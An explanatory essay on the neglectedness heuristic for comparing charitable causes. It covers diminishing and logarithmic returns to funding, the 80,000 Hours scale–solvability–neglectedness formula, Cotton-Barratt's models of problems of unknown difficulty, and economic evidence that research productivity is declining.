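# Diminishing Marginal Returns and Neglectedness in Comparing Causes

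## What is the neglectedness heuristic, and what does it assume?

The neglectedness heuristic is the rule that, other things equal, one should prefer the cause with fewer resources. A cause is any problem that people put money and work into, such as malaria, factory farming or AI safety (technical and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI). The rule is most popular in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out where money and work do the most good. People in the movement use it to choose careers as well as donations.

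A donor with $1 million might be choosing between two equally important causes, one that receives $10 million a year and one that receives $1 billion. The gift would increase the first cause's annual funding by 10% and the second's by 0.1%. The neglectedness heuristic favours the first cause because it assumes that people working on the second have already done most of what was cheap and effective. This is an assumption about how the good done in a cause depends on the resources put into it, and critics dispute how often it holds.

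### Where the rule came from

In 2012 the staff of GiveWell Labs, a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell, were asking how a funder should pick causes. The project later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *Strategic cause selection*, which gives the project's early criteria for a good cause, lists a shortage of other strong philanthropists as one of them. GiveWell's staff had heard of a donor who avoided global health because the Gates Foundation was probably finding most of the best opportunities there. They partly agreed, but thought that excellent results from existing funders could also be a sign of room for more. A few months into the work, Karnofsky (2012), in *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes*, described choosing causes by their potential impact and by how far other philanthropists had underinvested in them. Of 82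 foundations the team examined, two worked on nuclear non-proliferation, one on biological threats, and none on any other global catastrophic risk except climate change.

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, adopted the criteria soon afterwards. Its *A framework for strategically selecting a cause* (2013) recommended causes that are important, tractable and uncrowded, and credited these terms to GiveWell Labs. "Neglectedness" later became the usual word for uncrowdedness. Coefficient Giving, the funder that introduced the criteria, has since relaxed its preference for neglected causes. Its *Strategic Cause Selection* still favors causes that get less attention from others, but gives importance much more weight than the funder did a decade ago and allows grants in crowded fields that are important enough.

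### Returns, marginal and average

A cause's returns function relates the resources put into the cause to the total good done there. Dalton (2017) used the term in *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* to make discussions of how much more money a charity needs more precise. The average return is total good divided by total resources. The marginal return is the extra good that one more unit of resources does, which is the slope of the returns function. Returns diminish when the marginal return falls as resources rise. The figures below, for an imaginary health programme, show the difference between average and marginal returns.

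| Yearly budget | Lives saved | Average return (lives per $1 million) | Marginal return over the last $10 million (lives per $1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| $20 million | 1,600 | 80 | 60 |
| $30 million | 2,000 | 67 | 40 |
| $40 million | 2,300 | 58 | 30 |
| $50 million | 2,500 | 50 | 20 |

At $50 million, the programme saves an average of 50 lives per million dollars, but its last $10 million saved only 20 per million. A donor who divided lives saved by budget would overestimate the effect of a further gift by a factor of at least 2.5. Funders who compare causes therefore care about marginal returns. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) describes how Open Philanthropy tried to equalise these returns across its global health and wellbeing grants. If the next dollar does more good in one place than in another, moving money there increases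 the total good done.

The table shows a single cause as its funding grows, but the heuristic compares two different causes, which requires a further assumption. Suppose the donor's large cause has the same returns function as this programme, but a hundred times bigger, so that its first $1 billion saves 100,000 lives. Returns diminish in both causes, but the large cause at $1 billion has the same marginal return as the small one at $10 million, because both correspond to the top row of the table. Diminishing returns favour the smaller cause only if its returns function is not smaller in the same proportion as its funding. Oesterheld (2020), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, makes this point about the scale of the curves and adds that their shapes can also differ.

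### Why returns should fall at all

The usual reason for diminishing returns is that people take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours gives the example of mosquito nets. The first nets go where malaria is worst. Later ones go to people at lower risk and so prevent fewer cases, and once nearly everyone has a net, further spending achieves nothing. In his 2016 talk *Prospecting for Gold*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, compared this to gold mining. The first arrivals pick nuggets off the ground, the next need shovels, and later arrivals need heavy machinery for each extra ounce. He thought the first book on superintelligence mattered much more than the 101st would.

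The heuristic assumes that opportunities differ in quality and that the good ones tend to be taken early. This does not require much foresight. In an essay on research fields, Cotton-Barratt considered researchers who know nothing about which problems are hard and so work on all of them equally. They still finish the easy ones first.

Economists use the phrase "diminishing returns" for something narrower. The textbook law concerns one input that grows while the others stay fixed. A farmer who hires more and more labourers for the same field gets less from each additional one, because each has less land to work, and this happens even if the labourers are equally able and the soil is uniform. Money given to a cause can buy staff, equipment and offices together. When all inputs grow at once, the textbook law makes no prediction. Returns may still fall because the best projects run out, but that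 is an empirical claim about the cause in question, and one has to check it there. (Some causes do have an input that is nearly fixed in the short run, experienced managers for instance, and then the textbook law applies too.)

### The three factors

80,000 Hours later turned the informal criteria into a formula. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, written mostly in 2017, splits the good that an extra person or dollar does into scale, solvability and neglectedness:

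- Scale = good done ÷ share of the problem solved (in %)
- Solvability = share of the problem solved (in %) ÷ growth in resources (in %)
- Neglectedness = growth in resources (in %) ÷ number of people or dollars added

When scale, solvability and neglectedness are multiplied together, the share of the problem solved cancels between scale and solvability, and the growth in resources cancels between solvability and neglectedness. This leaves the marginal return, which is the good done per additional person or dollar. The formula therefore holds for every cause, whatever the shape of its returns function. It is useful because a person may be able to estimate the three factors separately when they can't estimate the marginal return directly.

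Neglectedness in this sense depends only on how much money a cause already has. If a cause has R dollars, one more dollar is an increase of 1/R, so a cause with a hundredth of the funding scores a hundred times higher. Solvability, as Cotton-Barratt noted, is what economists call an elasticity, which relates a proportional increase in work to the proportion of the problem it solves. (A strict elasticity would measure progress as a percentage of the progress made so far, not of the whole problem.) 80,000 Hours estimates solvability by asking what share of the problem would be solved by doubling the resources. This definition replaced an earlier qualitative score, according to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017).

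All the assumptions about diminishing returns enter through this elasticity. Return to the donor with $1 million, and let the two problems be equal in scale:

| Cause | Increase from the gift | % of problem solved per 1% increase | % of problem solved by the gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, $1 billion | 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Small, same elasticity | 10% | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Small, elasticity 10 times lower | 10% | 0.005 | 0.05 |
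| Small, elasticity 100 times lower | 10% | 0.0005 | 0.005 |

The small cause gets the full hundredfold advantage only if its elasticity is no lower than the large one's. If elasticity falls with size, the advantage shrinks, and it vanishes when elasticity falls in the same proportion as resources. This last case is easy to find in practice. If each tree costs the same to plant and does the same good, doubling a large planting programme adds more trees than doubling a small one, so the elasticity is proportional to the programme's size. A dollar plants the same number of trees in either programme, and crowdedness doesn't help a donor choose between them. By contrast, an elasticity that stays the same at every size gives logarithmic returns, in which each doubling of resources adds the same amount of good.

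In 80,000 Hours' scoring system, a difference in solvability can cancel out a large advantage in neglectedness. Two points on any factor stand for a tenfold difference. A cause that receives $10 million a year scores 8 for neglectedness, and one that receives $1 billion scores 4. The organisation treats a four-point gap in total scores as reasonable grounds for confidence and a gap of three or fewer as a close call, so if the causes tied on the other factors, neglectedness would be barely enough to settle the donor's choice. But if doubling the small field would solve 0.1% of its problem and doubling the large field would solve 10%, the small one would score four points lower on solvability and the totals would be equal. Solvability is also the factor that 80,000 Hours finds hardest to score, since it requires forecasting what extra resources would achieve rather than counting the resources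 already there.

### What to count

The most important choice in counting the effort devoted to a field is whether to use the stock, which is all the effort accumulated since the field began, or the flow, which is what people spend on it each year. Common measures of neglectedness use the flow. 80,000 Hours scores a problem by direct annual spending, current full-time staff and active supporters. Coefficient Giving also uses yearly figures: over $80 billion for cancer research compared with $800 million for tuberculosis, and $10–15 million of philanthropic money for lead poisoning before the organisation launched a fund for it in 2024. By contrast, Cotton-Barratt used the stock when he modelled the chance that extra research solves a problem, dividing a constant by the total invested so far.

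The stock of resources a cause has received over time better indicates how many of its opportunities have been taken when achievements are permanent. Nobody needs to prove a theorem or invent a vaccine a second time, so work done twenty years ago has permanently used up some opportunities. The current flow of resources is a better indicator when needs recur. Bed nets wear out and people fall ill again, so a cause that received a lot of money in the past may have excellent opportunities this year if its funders have left.

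Yearly spending and total spending to date can rank fields very differently. A field that has received $100 million a year for twenty years has a total of $2 billion. A young field whose budget has doubled every year until it reached $100 million has a total of just under $200 million. The two fields are equally neglected by yearly spending, but the young one is about ten times more neglected by total spending.

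A similar ambiguity arises for single organisations. A reader commenting on *Returns functions and funding gaps* asked whether the funding axis of a returns function means the total a charity expects for a period or new money that arrives during it. Unexpected money is likely to go to the least valuable activity still on the list, so returns diminish. A large sum promised in advance can pay for a more ambitious plan, and then returns may rise.

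Analysts must also choose whose effort to count. Few institutes work directly on the causes of ageing, but a great deal of biomedical research contributes to the subject indirectly. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort and accounts for indirect effort under solvability, because doubling direct effort will solve less of the problem if most useful work is indirect. It also assumes that at least $1 million goes to any problem unless a thorough search has shown otherwise. This is a sensible precaution because the neglectedness score grows without limit as known spending nears zero.

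Estimates of importance and funding also have to cover the same problem. *ITN 201*, a guide to rough estimates of this kind, warns against defining a problem broadly when judging its importance and narrowly when adding up its funding. For example, a small malaria project in one country would look far more promising than it is if someone compared the whole burden of malaria with that project's budget alone.

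### Three meanings of "neglected"

The word itself causes trouble, because people use it for at least three things.

In the simplest sense, a neglected cause is one that has few resources devoted to it. The term has this meaning in 80,000 Hours' formula and in *Neglectedness*, an entry in the effective altruism movement's online reference work on the EA Forum. Cotton-Barratt prefers the term "uncrowdedness", since "neglectedness" can suggest that a cause ought to have more resources.

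"Neglected" can also mean that a cause gets fewer resources than it deserves. Open Philanthropy has used the word this way, looking for work with little support relative to its importance. A cause can be neglected in this sense while receiving billions, and a hopeless cause with a tiny budget may already have all that it deserves. The claim is easy to make, since *Everything is neglected* points out that it holds for virtually every issue that charities work on, because giving has stayed near 2% of income for decades. Using this sense of neglectedness in the three-factor formula also leads to double counting. Cancer causes about eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis and gets about a hundred times the research money, so tuberculosis gets roughly a twelfth as much per death. Someone who entered that twelvefold gap as neglectedness, and then multiplied by scale, would count the number of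 deaths twice.

A cause may also count as neglected because other people value it less than the donor does. 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014), by Paul Christiano, argues that a donor who cares about something K times more than society does should expect about K times the impact from working on it. Suppose society would exchange a basket of ordinary goods for ten units of relief from animal suffering, and the donor would exchange it for one. If other funders follow society's values, the basket and the ten units cost the same. A donor who buys the ten units therefore gets what they consider ten baskets' worth of value for the price of one. The argument covers opportunities that others are almost willing to fund, but gives no guarantee for projects that nobody would consider. The right comparison is with the least committed person who still invests in the cause, who may care about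 it much more than the average citizen does.

If neglectedness is defined more loosely, the heuristic becomes true by definition. In 2013, 80,000 Hours called a cause uncrowded if more resources would lead to more effective work, which comes close to saying that its marginal return is high. Oesterheld regards this as what donors really want to know, and both the amount of resources and the gap in values as proxies for it. From here on, "neglected" means only that a cause has few resources, and "crowdedness" means the amount it already has, so a neglected cause can still have a low marginal return.

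## Why would returns be logarithmic?

If returns are logarithmic and the donor's two causes are equally solvable, the small one keeps its full hundredfold advantage. In a series of essays from 2014 and 2015, Cotton-Barratt gave two arguments for expecting logarithmic returns, one about a single problem of unknown difficulty and the other about a field with many problems.

### One problem of unknown difficulty

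Some problems need solving only once, and nobody knows beforehand how much work they will take. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, the first essay in the series, gives economical fusion power and a written description of human values as examples. In its model, each problem has a difficulty D, the amount of resources needed to solve it. Spending less than D achieves nothing, so the true returns function is a step. Because nobody knows where the step is, the expected returns function is a smooth curve.

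Suppose a funder believes that D lies between a and b and thinks every order of magnitude in that range equally likely. The chance of success by the time spending reaches x is then the share of the range that x has covered on a logarithmic scale (ln is the natural logarithm):

chance of success by x = ln(x/a) / ln(b/a)

The marginal return is the slope of this curve:

marginal return at x = 1 / (x ln(b/a))

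Since ln(b/a) is a constant, the marginal return is proportional to 1/x, and each doubling of resources adds the same chance of success.

If a is $1 million and b is $10 billion, the range covers four orders of magnitude, each with a 25% chance of containing D. Covering the first, from $1 million to $10 million, costs $9 million, while covering the last costs $9 billion. Judged before any money is spent, a dollar around the $100 million mark is ten times as valuable as one around the $1 billion mark.

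A funder who joins later also knows that the problem is still unsolved after x dollars. This rules out every difficulty below x and leaves the range from x to b, so the marginal return becomes 1/(x ln(b/x)).

| Spent so far | Chance of success by then | Marginal return seen from the start (percentage points per $1 million) | Marginal return if still unsolved (percentage points per $1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
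| $100 million | 50% | 0.109 | 0.217 |
| $1 billion | 75% | 0.011 | 0.043 |
| $5 billion | 92% | 0.002 | 0.029 |
| $9 billion | 99% | 0.001 | 0.105 |

Between $100 million and $1 billion, the marginal return now falls only by a factor of five. Failure makes the problem look harder, but it also concentrates the probability in the rest of the range. Past about $3.7 billion (b divided by e, the base of natural logarithms), the marginal return rises again because the funder is certain that $10 billion will be enough.

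Few funders should be that certain that a solution exists. In a discussion under *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, a reader asked about problems that may be impossible, and the reply was to multiply the value of the work by the current probability that a solution exists. That probability drops with each failure. If it starts at 80% in the example, it falls to two thirds after $100 million is spent without success and to one half after $1 billion. The marginal return falls by a factor of 6.7 between those two spending levels, and this factor gets closer to ten the more the funder doubts that a solution exists.

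The neglected problem's advantage is a factor of exactly ten if there is no upper limit. Someone who doesn't know even the scale of a problem might use a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that D exceeds x shrinks as a power of x. After x dollars without success, the marginal return is then α/x, where the constant α depends on how quickly that chance shrinks. Cotton-Barratt preferred the model with limits, partly because people can guess an upper limit more easily than they can guess α. If two unsolved problems have the same range and one has received ten times as much money as the other, the neglected problem's advantage in these versions is a factor of between five and ten.

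Cotton-Barratt treated the assumption that every order of magnitude is equally likely as an approximation, not as anyone's exact belief. He thought the model could be used when a person is really unsure of the order of magnitude of D, for instance because no range from X to 10X has more than a 30% chance of containing it. Such uncertainty tends to spread belief over a wide, fairly smooth hump, and a flat line approximates the middle of that hump tolerably well. In the example he drew, the approximation was rarely wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range.

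Another worry is that an extra $100 will obviously not solve fusion today, whatever the formula gives. What the money can do is bring the solution forward. If the world spends R dollars in the year when it finds the solution, one extra dollar spent now moves the discovery up by 1/R of a year. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, worked this out for a field whose spending grows at a steady rate and whose other funders do not react to the gift. The value of an extra dollar is then roughly

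pB / (R ln(y/z))

where R is this year's spending, B the yearly benefit of a solution, z the total spent so far, and p the chance of success by the time the total reaches y. For fusion he guessed yearly spending of $5 billion, a yearly benefit of $1,000 billion, and a 50% chance of success by the time the total had grown a hundredfold. This gives about $22 of benefit per dollar. The calculation is very rough, but it shows that a model of one uncertain step can still give a value for small gifts. It also divides by the yearly flow of resources, not by the stock. If two fields grow at the same steady rate, it makes no difference to their ranking which of these one uses, since each field's stock is then the same multiple of its flow.

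### A field with many problems

The argument so far is about what the funder expects, but the money will achieve nothing until it reaches D. Cotton-Barratt made the stronger claim that a whole field's actual achievements will grow roughly with the logarithm of resources. He was thinking mainly of research fields, but also of lobbying for a range of related policy changes and of successive improvements in an industry.

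He assumed that the difficulties of the problems are spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, and that harder problems are on the whole neither more nor less beneficial than easier ones. He also assumed that the distribution of benefits is not too heavy-tailed, so no single problem is worth far more than the next best.

Suppose researchers know how hard each problem is but not how beneficial solving it would be, so they start with the easiest. Suppose also that 30 problems cost between $1 million and $10 million each, 30 cost between $10 million and $100 million, and 30 cost between $100 million and $1 billion. If the costs are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, the first batch costs about $120 million in total, the second $1.2 billion and the third $12 billion. Each batch does about the same amount of good, because benefit is unrelated to difficulty. Returns are logarithmic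 because the field has to multiply its total spending by about ten each time to do the same amount of good again.

Researchers who also knew the benefits would do better to start with the highest ratio of benefit to cost. These ratios span several orders of magnitude because costs do. If benefits vary less than costs, there is again a middle range where each order of magnitude contributes about the same total benefit. Returns are approximately logarithmic there too, though the range may begin and end at different levels of spending.

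The researchers mentioned earlier are at the other extreme, since they know nothing about the problems and work on all of them equally. They too finish the easiest problems first, but by then they have done part of the work on the harder ones. Each time they finish a problem, they divide their resources among fewer, so progress on each remaining one speeds up. Returns therefore diminish more slowly than the logarithmic law predicts.

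To see how large this effect is, Cotton-Barratt took 100 equally beneficial problems, starting at difficulty 1, with each 1.05 times as hard as the one before. The hardest has a difficulty of 125, and solving all 100 takes about 2,610 units of resources. (The essay's total of 2,484 leaves out the last problem.) Because the benefits are equal, solving the easiest problems first is also the optimal order. The table adds figures for that order to his figures for parallel work.

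| Resources used | Solved, easiest first | Cost of the next one | Solved, all in parallel | Cost of the next one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 49 | 11 | 16 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 50 | 58 | 34 |
| 2,000 | 94 | 98 | 81 | 47 |

Under the logarithmic law, the marginal return at 1,000 units should be a fifth of what it was at 200. It is about a quarter under parallel work, and between a fifth and a quarter when the easiest problems are solved first. The gap between the law and parallel work is wider at higher resource levels. Doubling resources from 1,000 to 2,000 should halve the marginal return under the law, but under parallel work it falls by a factor of only 1.4. With 200 problems, which cover more orders of magnitude, the factor is 1.9.

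Cotton-Barratt doubted that this slower decline matters much in practice. The decline happens because the list of open problems gets shorter, whereas in most fields more work seems to raise more questions. He thought the classification of finite simple groups in mathematics might be an exception. Researchers know something about their problems but not everything, so their results should fall between the two extremes. The extremes are fairly close to each other, which supports his case.

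The argument relies much more on the first assumption, that difficulties range over orders of magnitude. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* discusses a similar model, in which some lines of inquiry are many times more promising than others, and objects that such a model largely assumes its conclusion. This is a fair criticism of both derivations, because a logarithmic result is unsurprising if costs are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale. Still, the assumption is easier to check than the conclusion, since looking at what different discoveries in a field have cost is much simpler than adding up all the good the field has done. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) also compares the prediction with data, including drug approvals and historical research progress.

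### Steeper and flatter curves

Logarithmic returns belong to a family in which the marginal return is proportional to x^(−η), where x is the amount of resources and η measures how quickly returns diminish. Economists use the same family to describe how an extra dollar benefits people less as they get richer, and the Centre for Effective Altruism's *The value of money going to different groups* lists its best-known members. When η is 0, returns do not diminish; when it is 0.5, total benefit grows with the square root of resources; and when it is 1, total benefit grows with the logarithm. When η is above 1, total benefit approaches a ceiling.

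| η | Marginal return after a fourfold rise in resources | Advantage of a cause with a hundredth of the resources |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 10 times |
| 1 | 1/4 | 100 times |
| 2 | 1/16 | 10,000 times |

The last column assumes that both causes have the same returns function. The exponent matters a great deal to a donor comparing a $10 million cause with a $1 billion one. In the three-factor formula, it affects solvability, which is proportional to x^(1−η). With square-root returns, the larger cause has ten times the solvability of the smaller one, which cuts the smaller one's advantage by nine tenths.

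The supply of opportunities determines η. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* considers a funder who takes the most cost-effective opportunities first. Let q be the good an opportunity does per dollar, and suppose the amount of money that can be spent at each level of q is proportional to q^p, where p is below −1. Total spending on opportunities at least as good as q is then proportional to q^(p+1). The marginal return is q, so it is proportional to total spending raised to the power 1/(p+1), which means η = 1/(−p−1). An inverse-square distribution (p = −2) gives η = 1, so returns are logarithmic.

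The exponent η depends on how many more opportunities a funder finds by lowering the standard. Suppose a funder has used up every opportunity above a certain cost-effectiveness and then halves that threshold. If η = 1, the total amount the funder can spend doubles. If η = 0.5, it quadruples, and if η = 2, it grows by only about 40%.

In the model of a field with many problems, if all problems are equally beneficial, cost-effectiveness is 1 divided by difficulty, and an even spread of difficulties on a logarithmic scale gives an inverse-square distribution of opportunities. If harder problems are more beneficial, returns diminish more slowly. For example, if benefit grows with the square root of difficulty, η is 0.5. If the simplest discoveries are the most beneficial, as Cotton-Barratt thought they sometimes are, η is above 1.

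In a comment on *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Cotton-Barratt still found the logarithmic model natural for the difficulty of important breakthroughs. He was less sure about opportunities to fund research, since a funder who advertises can find any amount of mediocre research to pay for. He also pointed out that other funders change the distribution. If they have already taken all the best opportunities, those that remain may be about equally good, so the next donor faces a flatter curve than the first did.

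Funders have used different exponents for different kinds of work. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that Open Philanthropy modelled the returns to GiveWell's recommendations with η = 0.375 in 2021, which means that quadrupling funding reduces the marginal return to about 59% of its original level. For research and advocacy, which depend more on people, Open Philanthropy has a prior that returns are closer to logarithmic. Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022*, explain the difference with invented figures. In their units, 1,000x means a thousand times as much good as giving the money to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The first $10 million for a bednet charity might achieve 1,100x and the next $10 million 1,000x, because the charity can expand to a place with only slightly less malaria.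 For a charity that researches malaria treatments, the figures might be 2,000x and 500x, because there may not be enough specialists to hire.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) assumes that a year's progress in AI safety research grows with spending to the power 0.3. The marginal return then has η = 0.7, and doubling a year's spending yields 1.23 times as much progress. The paper's 90% interval for the power is 0.1 to 0.6, which corresponds to η between 0.4 and 0.9. Cook made these estimates and wrote that some of the model's inputs had received about five minutes' thought. None of these exponents was measured, but funders and modellers tend to choose values of η at or below 1. If they are right, treating all returns as logarithmic will more often exaggerate the advantage of neglected causes than understate it.

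### How much problems can differ in solvability

Some people in effective altruism also conclude from the logarithmic model that most problems worth considering differ little in solvability (which they usually call tractability). Suppose that doubling the resources for a baseline problem gives a 10% chance of a solution. A problem ten times more solvable would almost certainly be solved by a single doubling, and such opportunities are rare. A problem ten times less solvable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times its present resources, for the same 10% chance. Most problems that have a solution seem easier than that. Nearly all of them should therefore be within a factor of ten of the baseline in either direction, a 100-fold range in total.

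The formulas for a single problem support the same conclusion. If D might lie anywhere within one order of magnitude, a doubling adds 30 percentage points to the chance of success. If it might lie anywhere within ten orders of magnitude, a doubling still adds 3 points. Cotton-Barratt had noticed this earlier with his formula for solvability, p/ln(y/z), in which the logarithm rarely changes the answer by more than a factor of about ten. Someone who thinks a problem will take a million times the work done so far, instead of a hundred times, should lower their estimate of its solvability by only a factor of three.

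If this is right, the neglectedness heuristic is much more useful. The small cause in the donor's choice lost its whole advantage when its elasticity was 100 times lower than the large cause's. On this view, a gap that large is possible but needs a specific explanation, and a donor should not just assume it to cancel out a large difference in funding.

The laws of physics may forbid a solution, as they do for a perpetual motion machine, in which case p is close to zero. A solution may exist but cost far more than any foreseeable budget. Cotton-Barratt gave the example of sending people to other stars. Researchers may also have no plan for solving the problem, so they cannot put more money to use. Some tasks have linear returns, such as planting trees at a constant cost per tree.

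If returns are logarithmic, a problem's solvability stays constant as it receives more resources, but two different problems may still differ in solvability. Treating them as similar requires a further judgement that few problems are either nearly solved or hopeless. That judgement is plausible for problems that people have worked on for some time and still find promising, but less so for a problem that nobody works on. People may have avoided such a problem for good reasons, and there may be no organisation that could spend the money.

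Cotton-Barratt offered the model as a starting point. It is an ignorance prior, a set of probabilities that a person adopts for lack of better information. Someone who knows how a problem is structured should drop it. With the Covid vaccine, for example, anyone could have seen that going from $1 million to $2 million would be worth less than later doublings. The conclusion about solvability is also only a starting point. It puts the burden of proof on people who claim that a problem is extraordinarily hard or easy, but they can meet it with a good account of the work that remains.

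### Where the approximation breaks

No returns function can be logarithmic all the way to zero resources. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a field that started with nothing would gain an infinite amount of good from its first dollar. How returns actually behave near zero depends on the field. If the 100 problems above are solved from easiest to hardest, the next problem takes about 1 unit of resources when the field has used 1 unit, and 11 when it has used 200. Under the logarithmic law, the marginal return would fall by a factor of 200 between those points, but it falls by a factor of only about ten, because no problem in the field is easier than the first one. A donor who applied the law to a tiny field would therefore overestimate its advantage by a factor of about 20. The error can be worse for a single problem, because the marginal return is zero until resources reach the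 smallest plausible difficulty.

The logarithmic law also fails at the end of a field. Once researchers have spent about 2,610 units on those 100 problems, further money achieves nothing, but the logarithm keeps rising. It is often hard to tell how close a field is to its end, particularly when new questions keep appearing.

Partial knowledge of the difficulty can also distort the curve. Cotton-Barratt considered a project that combines a part of unknown difficulty with a routine part that will certainly take 1,000 units. The project cannot succeed with less than 1,000 units, and if the unknown part may be easy, much of the probability of success lies just above that level. He also considered a problem that a slow, repetitive method is sure to solve with 100,000 units, though a quicker method may exist. Returns to searching for the quicker method are roughly logarithmic at first, but the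 chance of success jumps at 100,000 units.

Finally, a field may contain one discovery that is worth far more than all the others. Its actual returns are small until researchers make that discovery, very large when they do, and small again afterwards, so averaging over many problems no longer smooths them out. Cotton-Barratt excluded such fields from his argument by assumption and suggested treating them as a single problem of unknown difficulty, or with some mixture of the two models. The expected return can still be logarithmic, but it describes only what a funder should believe before the discovery. Until then, the funder can learn very little from the field's record about what the next dollar is worth.

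## Does research progress slow as effort accumulates?

The best-known evidence on this question comes from four economists. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research productivity in chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the US economy as a whole, and found it falling in all of them. Their definition is:

research productivity = yearly percentage growth in output ÷ effective number of researchers

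The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers. It therefore includes spending on laboratories and equipment, converted into the number of such workers that money would hire.

Computer chips are their clearest example. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's law. By 2014 the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers for each doubling as it did at the start. Because the rate of growth stayed the same, research productivity fell by a factor of about 18, or nearly 7% a year.

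The results for crops are similar. Between 1969 and 2009, research on improving corn seed grew about 23-fold, while yields only roughly doubled and grew no faster at the end than at the beginning. Across the US economy, research effort has also grown about 23-fold since the 1930s while economic growth has slowed, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. At that pace, a country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022), which reviews the controversy, calls decline the prevailing view.

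The economists looked at single products because research effort across the whole economy could rise without speeding up growth if researchers spread out over more and more products, each as easy to improve as before. Research productivity would then fall for the economy but hold steady for chips or corn. They looked inside firms for the same reason. Among listed US companies, growth in sales, staff or market value per unit of research fell by roughly 10% a year on average, though companies varied a great deal.

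For medicine, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" divides the years of life saved per 100,000 people by the number of publications or clinical trials. Each breast cancer trial was associated with more than 16 years saved in the mid-1980s and less than one by 2006. For all cancers together, productivity fell by 5.7% a year when measured per trial, but by only 0.6% when measured per publication. Falling mortality also has causes other than recent research, such as less smoking, so these figures are weaker evidence than those for chips.

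### Percentages or absolute amounts

Constant percentage growth per researcher differs from constant benefit per researcher. When a draft of the paper appeared, Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* accepted that ideas were getting harder to find by the economists' measure, but asked why that measure should be the benchmark. The economists used it because they wanted to test an assumption in many growth models that a fixed number of researchers produces a steady percentage improvement forever. A donor instead wants to know how much good the next researcher will do.

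The two questions have opposite answers in the chip data. The example here assumes twenty doublings over forty years, with research effort growing steadily to 18 times its starting level. In the figures below, the first year's values are set to 1.

| Year | Researchers | Transistors per chip | Doublings per researcher | Transistors added per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
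| 10 | 2.1 | 32 | 0.49 | 16 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 1,024 | 0.24 | 241 |
| 30 | 8.7 | 32,768 | 0.11 | 3,750 |
| 40 | 18 | 1,048,576 | 0.06 | 58,000 |

A researcher achieves 18 times less at the end than at the start if output is measured in doublings of the transistor count, but 58,000 times more if it is measured in transistors. If effort had been growing at the same rate before year 0, the total effort to date also rose 18-fold. Doublings then follow the logarithmic law exactly, with each doubling of total effort yielding 4.8 doublings of the transistor count. The transistor count therefore grows with total effort to the power 4.8, so returns increase strongly by that measure.

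Neither column measures the benefit to anyone. A chip with twice as many transistors is not obviously twice as useful, and the usefulness of a doubling may not stay constant. Each doubling took about 15.5% more research effort than the one before. If each doubling also did at least that much more good than the one before, benefit per researcher did not fall.

Chips are an extreme case, however. With steady percentage growth, the absolute gain per researcher rises only if output has grown by a larger factor than effort. In the economists' other long series, it has not:

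| Series | Effort rose | Output rose | Percentage gain per researcher | Absolute gain per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, twenty doublings | 18-fold | 1,000,000-fold | fell 18-fold | rose 58,000-fold |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | about 2-fold | fell at least 23-fold | fell about 12-fold or more |
| US productivity since the 1930s | 23-fold | 3- to 4-fold | fell 41-fold | fell 10- to 14-fold |

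The figures in the last column for corn and the US economy are rough calculations from the other figures, but no plausible correction would turn those falls into rises. The measurement objection therefore rules out the chip example as evidence of diminishing benefits, but most of the other evidence still holds.

It also doesn't affect the results for medicine, because years of life are already an absolute measure. An absolute measure suits lives saved, since the ten-thousandth life matters as much as the first. New drugs are also measured by an absolute count. US regulators approved about a fifth as many per unit of research in 2015 as in 1970, after research effort had grown roughly ninefold.

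For a risk, percentages can hide diminishing returns. Suppose a field halves a 16% chance of catastrophe with each unit of effort. In percentage terms its researchers are as productive as ever. But the first unit removes eight percentage points of risk and the fourth removes only one. If what matters is the chance that the catastrophe happens, the fourth unit did an eighth as much good. (Percentages flatter late work when the quantity is shrinking and penalise it when the quantity is growing.)

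The exponent η describes how quickly the marginal return falls, and equals 1 under the logarithmic law. If total effort to date grew by the same factor as yearly effort, the absolute figures give an η of about 0.7 for new drugs, between 0.7 and 0.85 for the US economy, and about 0.8 or more for corn. These estimates are crude but close to the values funders and modellers have guessed. They suggest that returns to research diminish, perhaps somewhat more slowly than the logarithmic law predicts.

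### Earlier claims of a logarithmic law

In *Scientific Progress* (1978), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that the number of first-rate discoveries grows with the logarithm of the total effort spent. This would explain why major discoveries seemed to arrive at a fairly steady pace even though scientific effort had long been growing exponentially. In his account, less important results grow faster, as some power of effort, and routine results grow in proportion to effort.

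The same science can have constant returns measured in papers and logarithmic returns measured in breakthroughs. But it is hard to decide what counts as a breakthrough. If historians tend to name about the same number for every decade, they will find a steady pace whatever scientists have done, and the logarithmic law will result from that habit. Drug approvals and crop yields avoid this problem because nobody has to judge their importance afterwards.

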